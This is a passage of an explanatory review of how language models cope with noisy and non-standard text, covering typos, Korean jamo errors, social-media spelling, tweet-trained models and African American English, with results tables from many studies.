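With the same training data, the byte model was 7.4 points ahead on noisy text and 1.5 ahead on clean text. But Llama 3.1 matched it on noisy text, so far more training data can make up for a subword model's lack of access to letters there. More data did not help with the letter tasks, where Llama 3.1 scored below the model trained on less data. Evidently a model can handle misspelled words without having learned how words are spelled. Training on many of the unusual subword sequences that misspellings produce may be enough, though these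 figures cannot confirm this.

### Reading bytes is not enough

In *MANTa*, Godey, Castagné and colleagues (2022) give further reason to doubt the tokeniser explanation. Their model, also called MANTa, reads bytes and learns where to divide the text during pretraining. They compared it with a subword model (T5) and a byte-level model like ByT5, all with roughly 60 million parameters or somewhat more, at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions.

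MANTa, the byte-level model and T5 performed similarly when only the test data contained this noise. When the fine-tuning data was noisy too, MANTa and the byte-level model remained robust at every noise level, while T5's accuracy fell quickly.

The first result conflicts with Xue and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for bytes even on unseen noise. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The MANTa study's noise didn't include changes of capitals, where ByT5 gained most. Its models were also much smaller, and Godey and colleagues limited the byte-level model's pretraining time to match MANTa's, so it may have been undertrained. But ByT5 also beat mT5 by 7 points on missing letters, and neither study shows whether that gap comes from the larger models, the task or the languages.

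The second result has better support. Belinkov and Bisk's letter-based charCNN also recovered after training on typos, while Kumar and colleagues' BERT, which reads subword pieces, still lost accuracy on typos after fine-tuning on them. This is probably because a model that reads letters can learn a general pattern, such as that a letter is sometimes missing, and apply it to any word. A subword model has to learn separately what each new combination of pieces stands for.

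Godey and colleagues also tested the models on naturally noisy text by having them label user comments as toxic or not. MANTa scored 93.2% and T5 91.5%, although the T5 figure comes from another research team. MANTa's advantage looks real but small, as one would expect if most comments contain few misspellings that affect the label.

### When the typo is inside the character

Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into square blocks, one for each syllable. People type the letters one at a time. The block 감 ("gam") consists of ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. If the typist misses the last key, the result is 가 ("ga"), which is also a valid block, and 감기 ("a cold") becomes 가기 ("going"). If the typist hits the keys in the wrong order, the block breaks into separate letters, ㄱㅁㅏ. One typing error can therefore replace a whole character with another or split it into several, and either way the tokeniser receives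 different text.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, simulated four slips of this kind, and also deleted spaces. They applied each at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or spaces), to 35,030 four-option questions from Korean examinations, and left the answer options unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five rates:

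| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Last letter of block missing | Letter repeated | Letters in wrong order | Spaces missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5, 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5, 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

At the highest noise rate, the larger EXAONE model lost 10 points, which is a lot when guessing alone scores 25%. It also lost more than the smaller EXAONE model when letters were in the wrong order. Korean training gave no obvious protection, since Qwen3, a general multilingual model, lost about as much as the three Korean models. Missing spaces had almost no effect, and Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenisers partly recover word boundaries on their own.

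Byte-level reading would help less here than in English, because the standard encoding stores a finished Korean block as a single three-byte character whose bytes do not correspond to the jamo. Losing the ㅁ in 감 changes one of the three bytes, pressing ㅓ for ㅏ changes two, and typing the letters in the wrong order replaces the three bytes with nine. A model would have to read the jamo themselves for a typo to change its input as little as it changes the keystrokes.

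Correcting the text first didn't work well either. Lee and Lee ran the questions through KoGEC, a program that corrects Korean grammar. It repaired some blocks that had split apart, but it often missed wrong blocks that were valid in themselves. It turned one badly garbled question about "accounting information" into a fluent question about "information". On questions with wrong-key typos, all four models did worse after correction.

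Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their scores on both clean questions and those with typos. A.X's score rose from 49.5 to 57.1 on clean questions and from 46.2 to 52.5 on those with wrong-key typos, so the gap between the two grew from 3.3 points to 4.6. This gap also grew in two of the other three models.

Typos detectably change a model's internal states. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier on those states to tell questions with typos from clean ones, using three of four kinds of typo, and tested it on the fourth. Given one question with a typo and one without, it picked out the one with the typo about 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Typos shifted the states in a similar direction whether or not the model answered correctly, so the classifier was not simply detecting questions that were hard for the model. Lee and Lee then requested step-by-step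 reasoning only when the classifier detected a probable typo, which kept most of the improvement from such reasoning on misspelled questions and shortened the models' output by about 37% on average.

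## How do models handle the spelling of social media?

Unlike most of the misspellings in the last section, much social-media spelling is deliberate. People stretch words ("sooorry"), abbreviate them ("u", or "tbh" for "to be honest") and spell them by sound ("dats", "neva"). As with a typo, a model has to work out which word the writer meant, but correcting a deliberate spelling may also lose information.

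### Why people write "ur"

Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, found little support for the popular explanations that people use non-standard spelling on social media because they can't spell or because Twitter's length limit forced them to shorten words. Earlier research had found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard words in text messages and people who didn't.

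To test the second explanation, Eisenstein measured the length of tweets in a collection of one million from when the limit was 140 characters. If people shortened words to save space, short forms should have been most common in tweets near the limit. But tweets with "about" averaged 89 characters and tweets with "bout" averaged 75, a much bigger difference than the one letter saved. The same was true of "your" and "ur", "with" and "wit", "going" and "goin", and "know" and "kno".

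Short forms seem to belong to brief, casual messages. "Lol" often marks a remark as not quite serious, and a spelling that reflects an accent or a regional word can show where the writer belongs. Some non-standard spellings are still mistakes. In a 2010 survey, more than half of the respondents agreed that people use non-standard spelling online because they are unsure of the correct one, and more than half agreed that people do it to represent their own dialect or accent.

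### Do word vectors capture these spellings?

In *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, Nguyen and Grieve (2020) trained word vectors on 14.1 million tweets from the London area and on 269 million Reddit comments. One of their two methods, skipgram, learns a word's vector only from the words near it, not its letters, so it gives "goin" and "going" similar vectors only if they appear near similar words.

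They collected 794 pairs of a standard and a non-standard spelling and measured how similar the two vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. These are the skipgram averages:

| Kind of spelling | Example | Pairs | Similarity to the standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | andddddd | 258 | 0.46 |
| Dropped g | goin | 233 | 0.48 |
| Missing vowels | grl | 45 | 0.48 |
| Neighbouring key | intetesting | 40 | 0.56 |
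| Swapped letters | myslef | 85 | 0.66 |
| Common misspelling | existance | 76 | 0.71 |
| British for American | flavour | 57 | 0.72 |
| Two unrelated words | | | 0.12 |

The three kinds of spelling that people most likely choose on purpose are the least similar to the standard spelling. Nguyen and Grieve suggest that people use deliberate spellings in particular situations, whereas a slip can happen anywhere. Their Reddit data fit this, as writers dropped the g in 3.8% of the relevant words in a forum for teenagers and 0.05% in one for legal advice. The kind of spelling still had a highly significant effect on similarity after they controlled for word frequency.

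They also tested whether the vectors reveal which kind of spelling a word has. A simple classifier predicted the kind from the difference between the two vectors in a pair. Some kinds mostly affect certain words (g-dropping mostly affects verbs), so a second classifier received only the standard word's vector and the variant's frequency, to show how much one could guess without the variant's vector. With skipgram vectors from Reddit, the first classifier had an F1 of 78 and the second 53. With vectors from the much smaller Twitter collection, the scores were 58 and 56, so the evidence there is very weak.

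These vectors are an old technology, with one fixed vector per word and none for spellings that appeared fewer than 20 times. Still, they show that a deliberate spelling has its own pattern of use. Linguists use the term "social meaning" for the information that such a choice conveys about the writer or the situation. Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021) argue in *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP* that language technology has largely overlooked it.

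### Normalise the text or adapt the model?

The language tools of the early 2010s performed poorly on tweets. Eisenstein cites a part-of-speech labelling program whose accuracy fell from 97% on the Wall Street Journal to 85% on Twitter, and a name-finding program whose F1 fell from 86 to 44. Researchers mainly responded by normalising the text, which means rewriting it in standard spelling before the program processes it, or adapting the program by training it on tweets.

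The right way to normalise a tweet is often unclear, even if examples like "dats why pluto is pluto" look simple. For example, "ain" could become "ain't" or "isn't". One widely used collection of normalised tweets avoids many hard cases by only replacing single words with single words. It leaves "imma" unchanged because it stands for several words ("I'm going to"), so the collection makes normalising look easier than it is.

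Normalising text can also remove meaning. Eisenstein's example is a tweet by the comedian Sarah Silverman, "Ya ur website suxx bro". Changing "bro" to "brother" makes it unclear whether she is talking to a sibling or a monk. It also ruins the joke, since she is playing the sort of person who ends sentences with "bro". Stretched words are a useful clue to strong opinions, and a normaliser would delete that clue before the text reached a sentiment classifier. Like Borenstein, Eisenstein objects that normalising favours one group's way of writing over others.

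Normalising loses less information in some cases. Czech speakers often leave out all accents in informal writing online. Náplava and colleagues found that doing so throughout a text lowered a translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points. Restoring the accents would remove little except a sign of informality, so normalising seems sensible there.

Eisenstein doubted adaptation because Twitter isn't one kind of text. It includes both hashtag jokes and official announcements from the British monarchy, so a program adapted to the average tweet may still fail on many others. Eisenstein also concluded that any fixed system would get worse with time, because the language of Twitter changes. That is right in principle, but the measured change was slow. Of the pairs of neighbouring words in a set of tweets, 24.4% did not occur in tweets collected a month apart, and this share rose to at most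 25.2% over gaps of about two years. The gap between tweets and news is far larger, since 64% of the word pairs in a sample of tweets did not occur in a standard collection of news text.

### Translating Reddit comments

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, built a test of translation from text that people had actually written online. Belinkov and Bisk had only put misspellings into clean talks. Michel and Neubig selected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese in four steps:

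1. They removed comments that contained links, came from bots or were in another language.
2. In English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word that never appeared in millions of sentences of clean text.
3. They trained a simple language model on the clean text and kept comments with a line that was less predictable than 99% of the clean sentences.
4. They dropped the most extreme comments and some of the mildest, drew 15,000 per language at random and paid professionals to translate them.

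After they had weeded out poor translations, about 1,000 test sentences remained for each direction of translation. They also kept between 5,800 and 36,000 samples per direction for training. They then trained ordinary translation systems on clean text and tested them before and after fine-tuning on the Reddit samples:

| Direction | Clean test (news or TED talks) | MTNT | MTNT after fine-tuning |
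|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 33.5 | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| French to English | 28.9 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| English to Japanese | 14.5 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Japanese to English | 13.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

The first two columns cover different sentences, so the difference between them is not strictly a robustness gap. The selection also favoured comments unlike the systems' training data, which guaranteed some of the loss in performance.

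Misspelling is probably a small part of the difficulty. A spell-checker found 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words in the English comments, ten times as many as in a news test set but fewer than volunteers left in the sentences they copied for Dhakal and colleagues. One French comment, which means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?", has no misspelled words, only a colloquial idiom and word order. The system's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro". After fine-tuning, it was "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?" The translations were also too formal, with too many phrases like "I do not" and too few like "I don't".

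The following year, 11 teams competed on new Reddit comments collected in the same way. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, report that the best system scored 47.9 from French to English, against 25.6 for the baseline, and 41.4 from English to French, against 22.1.

Much of this improvement came from better translation in general. The team from Charles University in Prague trained a larger and more modern model, which beat the baseline by more than 10 points before it was trained on any Reddit comments. Fine-tuning on the comments added only about 2 more, compared with about 8 for the weaker baseline. The winners, from Naver Labs Europe, gained more than 5 points by removing bad sentence pairs from their training data. They also adapted their system to social media, for example with a special symbol for emojis and separate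 labels for capital letters, and it did especially well on words written entirely in capitals.

One entry, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, directly tested normalising. The system wrote a clean version of each comment and used it alongside the original to translate. The team reported that the gains seemed to come from the extra training data they had made, not from the cleaning step.

Human raters also scored the translations and mostly agreed with BLEU. The exception was English to Japanese, where they preferred the system from the Japanese company NTT, which had the second-best BLEU score and used more colloquial Japanese than Naver's system. The organisers ran the competition again in 2020, with German instead of French and little or no training data of the same kind as the test text (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation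 Robustness*).

### Models trained on tweets

Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, collected seven tests in which a model classifies tweets, for example as ironic, hateful or positive. They used them to compare three versions of RoBERTa. One had learned from 160 gigabytes of general text, one only from 60 million tweets (3.6 gigabytes), and one from the general text and then the tweets. Their main scores come from whichever of three training runs did best on a separate validation set. Averaging all three runs gives a somewhat different result:

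| Pretraining | Chosen run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| Tweets only | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| General text, then tweets | 65.2 | 63.8 |

RoBERTa, the general model, did as well as the one trained only on tweets. Barbieri and colleagues point out that many tweets are written fairly formally, and that RoBERTa's training data included 38 gigabytes of text gathered through Reddit. Its tokeniser was not trained on tweets, but it split them into at most 7% more pieces than a tokeniser made for tweets. Further training on tweets improved RoBERTa's results by 3.9 points in the chosen runs, but by only 2.0 on average.

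Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020), in *BERTweet*, used far more tweets, 850 million of them, to train a model of BERT's size from scratch. They compared it with RoBERTa models of the same size and a larger size, and with a large multilingual model, XLM-R. All scores are on tweets:

| Task | BERTweet | RoBERTa, same size | RoBERTa, larger | XLM-R, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 94.1 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
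| Finding names | 56.5 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Judging sentiment | 73.2 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Detecting irony | 74.6 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 70.8 |

BERTweet beat RoBERTa of the same size in every test, although RoBERTa was trained on twice as much text. BERTweet probably succeeded where Barbieri and colleagues' tweets-only model didn't because it was trained on more tweets. Both studies used the same sentiment test, and their general models scored almost the same on it (71.3 and 71.6). Barbieri and colleagues' model, trained on 60 million tweets, scored 69.1, and BERTweet scored 73.2.

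The irony results are less reliable. General RoBERTa scored 71.0 in one study and averaged 59.7 in the other on the same collection of tweets, so fine-tuning details can matter more than the choice of pretraining data.

BERTweet's developers also ran each test after replacing non-standard words with standard ones from normalisation dictionaries. This lowered BERTweet's score by an average of 0.6 points across seven test sets, and that of the same-size RoBERTa by about 0.2. The losses are small, but even RoBERTa, which was trained on general text, gained nothing from normalisation, so by 2020 there was little reason to normalise tweets for models like these.

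### Did web-scale pretraining make tweet models unnecessary?

The larger general models matched BERTweet at finding names but not at judging sentiment or irony. This suggests that a larger model can make up for a lack of tweets in its training data on some tasks, and that tone is harder to learn from general text. Pretraining collections have since grown far beyond RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes and include much informal writing, which weakens the case for training a separate tweet model from scratch.

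Models also don't need to read individual letters to understand tweets. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (Agarwal, Sonawane and colleagues, 2025) compared the subword model T5 with models that read characters or bytes. On 1,800 test tweets, the character model CANINE got 72.9% right, T5 72.4%, and two sizes of the byte model ByT5 65.7% and 69.2%. CANINE's lead is about nine tweets, too few to show an advantage. The byte models may have done worse because the researchers had to cut long inputs short to save computing power, which affects byte models most.

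Newer tests cover what models write as well as what they recognise. *Far Out* (2026) tested models on slang from Australian and Indian English. When models had to supply the missing slang term themselves, none averaged more than 0.13 accuracy, and larger models also had trouble. When they chose from a list, average accuracy reached 0.8. Supplying the term is a harsh test, since several words may fit the same gap and a person might not guess the right one either, but the difference suggests that models recognise much more slang than they use. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared slang invented by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with entries in the Online Slang Dictionary and found systematic biases in how the models perceive slang.

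A model that translates social media posts can either standardise the spelling or preserve it. When a user writes "sooorry", a French translation could say "désolé" or "désoooolé", and both are defensible. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) examined what Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, does without instructions on which to prefer. It tends to correct spelling, expand abbreviations and add missing punctuation, but it copies emojis and most stretched words. It drops stretched words at the start of a sentence and replaces swear words with milder ones. A translator who wants to preserve the writer's voice would object to several of these choices. A score that compares the output with a single human translation will partly measure whether the model and the human translator made the same choices.

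Instructions in the prompt changed the style of Gemma's translations and raised their scores, but did not help with expressions the model couldn't already translate. Developers can therefore now get some of the effect of adaptation with a prompt, without training a new model. Extra training on tweets still makes sense for a small classifier that judges tone in millions of posts, where a large model would cost too much to run. In 2020, Barbieri and colleagues put the cost of pretraining each of their tweet models at about $4,000.

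## What happens when the text is in African American English or another dialect?

Typos and social-media spellings mostly change how words look. A dialect also has its own grammar, so a model can recognise every word in a sentence and still misinterpret it. Researchers have tested models on African American English (AAE) more than on any other dialect. According to a widely cited 1997 estimate, about 33 million people speak it, including roughly 80% of African Americans.

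### The grammar of AAE

Ziems, Chen and colleagues built a program that rewrites Standard American English (SAE) as AAE. For Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, the starting point was linguists' descriptions of the dialect, which they turned into rules for 11 features. The table shows eight of them, with "done" and "been" counting as one feature:

| Feature | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "is" or "are" | We better than before. | We are better than before. |
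| "Done" for a completed action | I done wrote it. | I had written it. |
| "Been" for the distant past | He been ate. | He ate a long time ago. |
| "It" for "there" | It's some milk in the fridge. | There is some milk in the fridge. |
| "Finna" for the near future | I'm finna leave. | I'm about to leave. |
| Verb without "-s" | She study linguistics. | She studies linguistics. |
| Negative concord | He don't have no camera. | He doesn't have a camera. |
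| Negative inversion | Can't nobody hear you. | Nobody can hear you. |
| Possession without "'s" | Rolanda bed | Rolanda's bed |

The other three are using "got" in place of "have", dropping "who" or "that" at the start of a relative clause, and a group of constructions with the word "ass".

Each dialect feature is grammatical only in certain contexts. Speakers of African American English can drop "is" only where Standard American English could shorten it. "She's a nurse" can become "She a nurse", but "is" stays in "I know who she is", which can't be shortened to "I know who she's". A program that dropped every "is" would therefore produce sentences that no speaker would say. Similarly, "ass" can strengthen only adjectives that come in degrees, so "a cold-ass day" is grammatical and "this finished-ass project" is not.

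The rules leave out the habitual "be". The AAE speakers who checked the program's output noticed places where it would fit, such as "Guatemala be accepting the Pet passport as proof of vaccination".

### Tweets mistaken for Danish

Much of the early evidence comes from Twitter. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) matched tweets with census data to find 830,000 strongly associated with African American neighbourhoods and vocabulary. These tweets followed documented patterns of African American English, and existing language tools handled them worse than tweets associated with white speakers.

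One of those tools was language identification, which sorts messages into English, Spanish and so on. It is often the first step in an analysis, since someone who studies American opinions may discard every tweet that the software does not label as English. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four identifiers on 20,000 tweets. Short tweets are hard to identify, so they compared tweets of similar length. In each cell of this table, the first number is the percentage of African American-aligned tweets that the software labelled as English, and the second is the percentage of white-aligned tweets:

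| Words in the tweet | langid.py | IBM Watson | Microsoft Azure | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 68.0 / 70.8 | 62.8 / 77.9 | 87.6 / 94.2 | 54.0 / 73.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 87.5 / 91.5 |
| 11 to 15 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 95.7 / 96.0 |
| More than 15 | 96.2 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

Results were better for the white-aligned tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gaps are mostly small for longer tweets, but 41.7% of the African American-aligned tweets in the collection have five words or fewer. Among tweets that short, relying on Twitter's own labels would undercount African American opinions by 27% relative to white ones (1 − 54.0/73.7).

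These errors do not all come from AAE grammar. The program langid.py was more than 99.9% confident that "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was Danish. "Den" is an AAE spelling of "then", but "af" is general internet slang, and both are also common Danish words.

Five years later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) measured how well large language models predicted tweets from the same collection, in bits per byte (lower is better). The best model, Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, scored 1.506 on the white-aligned tweets and 2.114 on the African American-aligned ones, which is 40% higher.

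The two sets of tweets differ in more than dialect, so dialect may not account for the whole gap. HELM also found that bits per byte predicted task accuracy poorly across model families. The result shows that OPT was much worse at predicting this kind of text, but not how many more mistakes it would make on tasks that use it.

### Rewriting a benchmark by rule

Ziems and colleagues measured mistakes directly by applying their rules to GLUE, a widely used set of English tests in which a model judges, for example, whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They also swapped words using a dictionary of 1,988 pairs, such as "sister" and "sista", extracted from the AAE tweets.

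AAE speakers in Atlanta then checked the grammar rules, with three judging each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. The speakers disliked the word "acceptability" in the instructions because it recalled old claims that AAE is improper English, so the final version asked whether the words and their order "make sense". At least two of the three approved 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. All three approved only 58% of the changes from "there" to "it" and 85% of the dropped possessives.

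Some changes kept the facts of a sentence but altered its tone. For example, the program turned "who had cut her off" into "done cut her off", and one speaker said people would use this phrase if they were getting angry as they told the story.

For a second test set, the speakers either approved the program's sentence or wrote their own. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, the 2019 relative of BERT, after ordinary fine-tuning on SAE:

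| Task | SAE | Grammar rules only | Grammar and vocabulary | Speaker-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| The same, in a much smaller dataset | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |

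In the first four tasks RoBERTa lost between 0.8 and 2.2 points on the fully rewritten text. The 2.2-point loss, on film reviews, raised its error rate by two-fifths, from 5.4% to 7.6%. The speaker-checked column covers fewer sentences (592 film reviews instead of 1,821), so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which applied its rules wherever possible, may make the text too dense in AAE features. Like HELM's word swaps, it probably exaggerates the effect of the features it covers and doesn't measure the effect of those it omits, such as habitual "be".

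Fine-tuning RoBERTa on both the original and the rewritten training data recovered much of the loss. Its score on rewritten film reviews rose from 92.4 to 93.9, and on the speaker-checked ones from 92.0 to 93.2. Its score on the SAE reviews did not fall (94.8).

### Which features changed the answers?

Ziems and colleagues also applied the features one at a time to the larger of the two tests about whether one sentence follows from another. They counted how often a correct answer became wrong:

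| Feature | Correct answers that became wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion | 1 of 11 | 9.1% |
| Negative concord | 43 of 625 | 6.9% |
| Vocabulary and spelling | 290 of 4,902 | 5.9% |
| Relative clauses | 19 of 324 | 5.9% |
| Dropped "is", "are" and other auxiliaries | 62 of 1,477 | 4.2% |
| "Been" and "done" | 14 of 457 | 3.1% |
| Verb endings | 44 of 1,526 | 2.9% |

Negative inversion ranks first because of a single sentence out of 11, so its true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.

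The figure for negative concord is much more reliable. In 29 of the 43 errors, RoBERTa switched to "contradiction". One pair consists of a remark that each state is different and a sentence about travelling within a state that includes the words "not see no resemblance". RoBERTa correctly judged that neither followed from the other until the second negative word was added. It had probably learned to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction.

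The program caused some of the vocabulary errors. For example, it changed "It was the right church" to "It was the rite church", which would also confuse a person.

### What later models misread

Translation reveals more than classification about how a model interprets a sentence, because a classifier only picks a label. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected AAE from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups. Four AAE speakers wrote SAE versions, producing 346 pairs. Models including GPT-4 then translated in both directions, and the AAE speakers rated the results.

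Most models wrote Standard American English (SAE) that sounded more human than their African American English (AAE). However, their translations from AAE into SAE kept less of the original's meaning and tone than their translations from SAE into AAE, which suggests that the models had trouble understanding AAE. Deleted swear words don't fully explain this gap, since it also appeared in texts without any.

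Deas and colleagues read the translations and found that models usually interpreted "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be" correctly. They did worse on forms that SAE also has but uses differently. GPT-4 translated "It used to be broken controllers" as "It used to be that controllers would break", though the speaker meant that there used to be broken controllers. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with "been" marking the distant past. A form like "he be running" is impossible in SAE, so it shows that a different grammar applies, whereas "it" and "been" are also ordinary SAE words. The researchers did not count these errors, so the pattern is only an impression.

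Models can also misread dialect in a consistent direction. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that label the emotion in tweets. The stronger models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in tweets with many AAE features as in tweets in general American English. For OpenAI's GPT models the ratio was 2.8. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy in AAE tweets at least 3.5 times as often. Average accuracy would not distinguish these errors from harmless ones.

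### Reasoning problems in AAE

Between September and December 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models on the 1,216 problems that their AAE speakers had rewritten. These problems are much harder than labelling a tweet and cover writing code (314), maths (300), logic (362) and planning (240). A planning problem lists the steps of a job and how long each takes, and the model has to work out the total time when some steps can overlap.

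The average pass rate was 59.7% in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. Every drop was statistically significant except Llama 3 8B's, from 48.9% to 48.0%.

These totals conceal very different patterns. The next table converts the pass rates for six of the models into the number of problems that each lost in AAE. A minus sign means that the model solved more problems in AAE than in SAE. (Lin and colleagues' results have the headings for logic and maths the wrong way round, since their overall averages come out right only when the two are swapped. The table corrects this.)

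| Model | Code | Maths | Logic | Planning | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | −2 | 7 | 23 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1 | 18 | 113 | 141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −11 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | −38 | 26 | 67 | 78 |
| Mixtral | 16 | 54 | 63 | 6 | 139 |
| Phi-3 Small | 114 | 18 | 2 | −1 | 133 |

GPT-4o's planning score fell from 78.3% to 31.2% when the problems were in African American English (AAE). Planning makes up a fifth of the test but accounts for 9.3 of the 11.6 points by which GPT-4o's overall pass rate fell. On the other 976 problems, its pass rate fell 2.9 points, from 84.4% to 81.6%. The overall drop is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-4o handles AAE in general.

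Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the collapse in its AAE planning score. With this request, it scored 76.2% on planning in SAE and 66.2% in AAE, and its overall gap between the two dialects shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. Its SAE planning score barely changed. Perhaps GPT-4o already wrote out its working for SAE planning problems but often answered the AAE versions immediately.

Phi-3 Small, a 7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, lost 114 of its 133 coding problems. An example from Lin and colleagues suggests a possible reason. An AAE problem began "you gon' write a python function, python_function", but GPT-4o treated this as a general remark and did not give the function that name. Automatic tests call a function by its name, so otherwise correct code fails if the function has the wrong name. If Phi-3 Small often made the same mistake, that would explain many of its losses.

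Prompting did not generally close the gap. Step-by-step reasoning widened GPT-4's gap from 6.7 points to 11.5. Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in SAE before solving it. This generally raised scores on both versions, but the AAE scores were still lower than the SAE scores without rephrasing. The answers were also longer, so an AAE speaker charged by the word would pay more and still get worse results.

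Models also answer knowledge questions less accurately in dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took only the questions that models had answered correctly in Standard American English and asked them again in African American English and Singaporean English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on yes-or-no questions and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. This method overstates the loss because it counts answers that changed from right to wrong but not those that changed from wrong to right. The drops across all questions were smaller.

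### Unfamiliar text or something more?

AAE might be hard for models simply because it is rare in their training data. Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.07% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text used for pretraining, contain AAE. Lin and colleagues' test problems were also less predictable for Llama 3.1 70B in AAE, with an average perplexity of 17.5, against 9.4 in SAE.

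Lin and colleagues' typo experiment shows that unfamiliarity explains only part of the larger models' drop in performance on AAE. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium still did better on SAE problems than on AAE when the SAE problems contained enough typos to match the perplexity of the AAE versions.

Lin and colleagues next tested whether grammar explained the drop in scores by inserting AAE features into the SAE problems with rules like those of Ziems and colleagues. Scores generally fell further with more features, but even the version with the most features lowered them less than the speakers' rewriting did.

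The speakers had evidently changed something that neither typos nor grammar rules reproduce. Lin and colleagues looked for the tokens that best distinguished the two sets of problems, and found the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" is not a well-known mark of AAE, but it occurs in phrases such as "wrap it up", which a speaker wrote where the SAE problem had asked the model to encode the answer. GPT-4o's performance tended to drop more on problems with more of these tokens (a correlation of −0.318). The correlation was weaker for a set of 12 textbook AAE features (−0.256). The tokens account for about 10% of the variation between problems and the textbook features for about 7%, so most of it remains unexplained.

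Some rewritten problems may also be harder for everybody. "Wrap it up" is a less exact instruction than "encode the answer" in any dialect. The non-speakers who checked the rewritten problems looked for changed facts, but a problem can keep all its facts and still become vaguer. Giving both versions to AAE speakers and comparing their scores would show how much of the gap this explains. Users would get worse answers in either case, because people do phrase requests this way.

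### Recognising AAE and writing it

Rewritten problems and tweets both differ somewhat from ordinary speech. De Timmerman and colleagues based their test on recorded interviews with AAE speakers. People often shift towards SAE when they talk to a stranger, so the researchers used only interviews by African American interviewers who were close to the speaker. They drew 100 excerpts of five turns each, and a linguist marked five features: habitual "be", dropped "is" or "are", verbs without "-s", "is" or "was" with a plural subject, and multiple negation.

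Models then had to judge whether each feature occurred in each excerpt. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that were right, recall is the share of real cases that it found, and F1 combines the two:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
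| BERT classifier trained on AAE interviews | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The chatbots found nearly every real case, including every habitual "be", but they also reported many that weren't there. The two models without reasoning were right less than a quarter of the time when they reported a missing "-s". Each model wrote its own instructions warning against false alarms, and these raised the F1 of Gemini with reasoning to 0.91. The scores for single features are rough because the 500 turns contain only 14 cases of habitual "be" and 12 of multiple negation, and one linguist marked them all.

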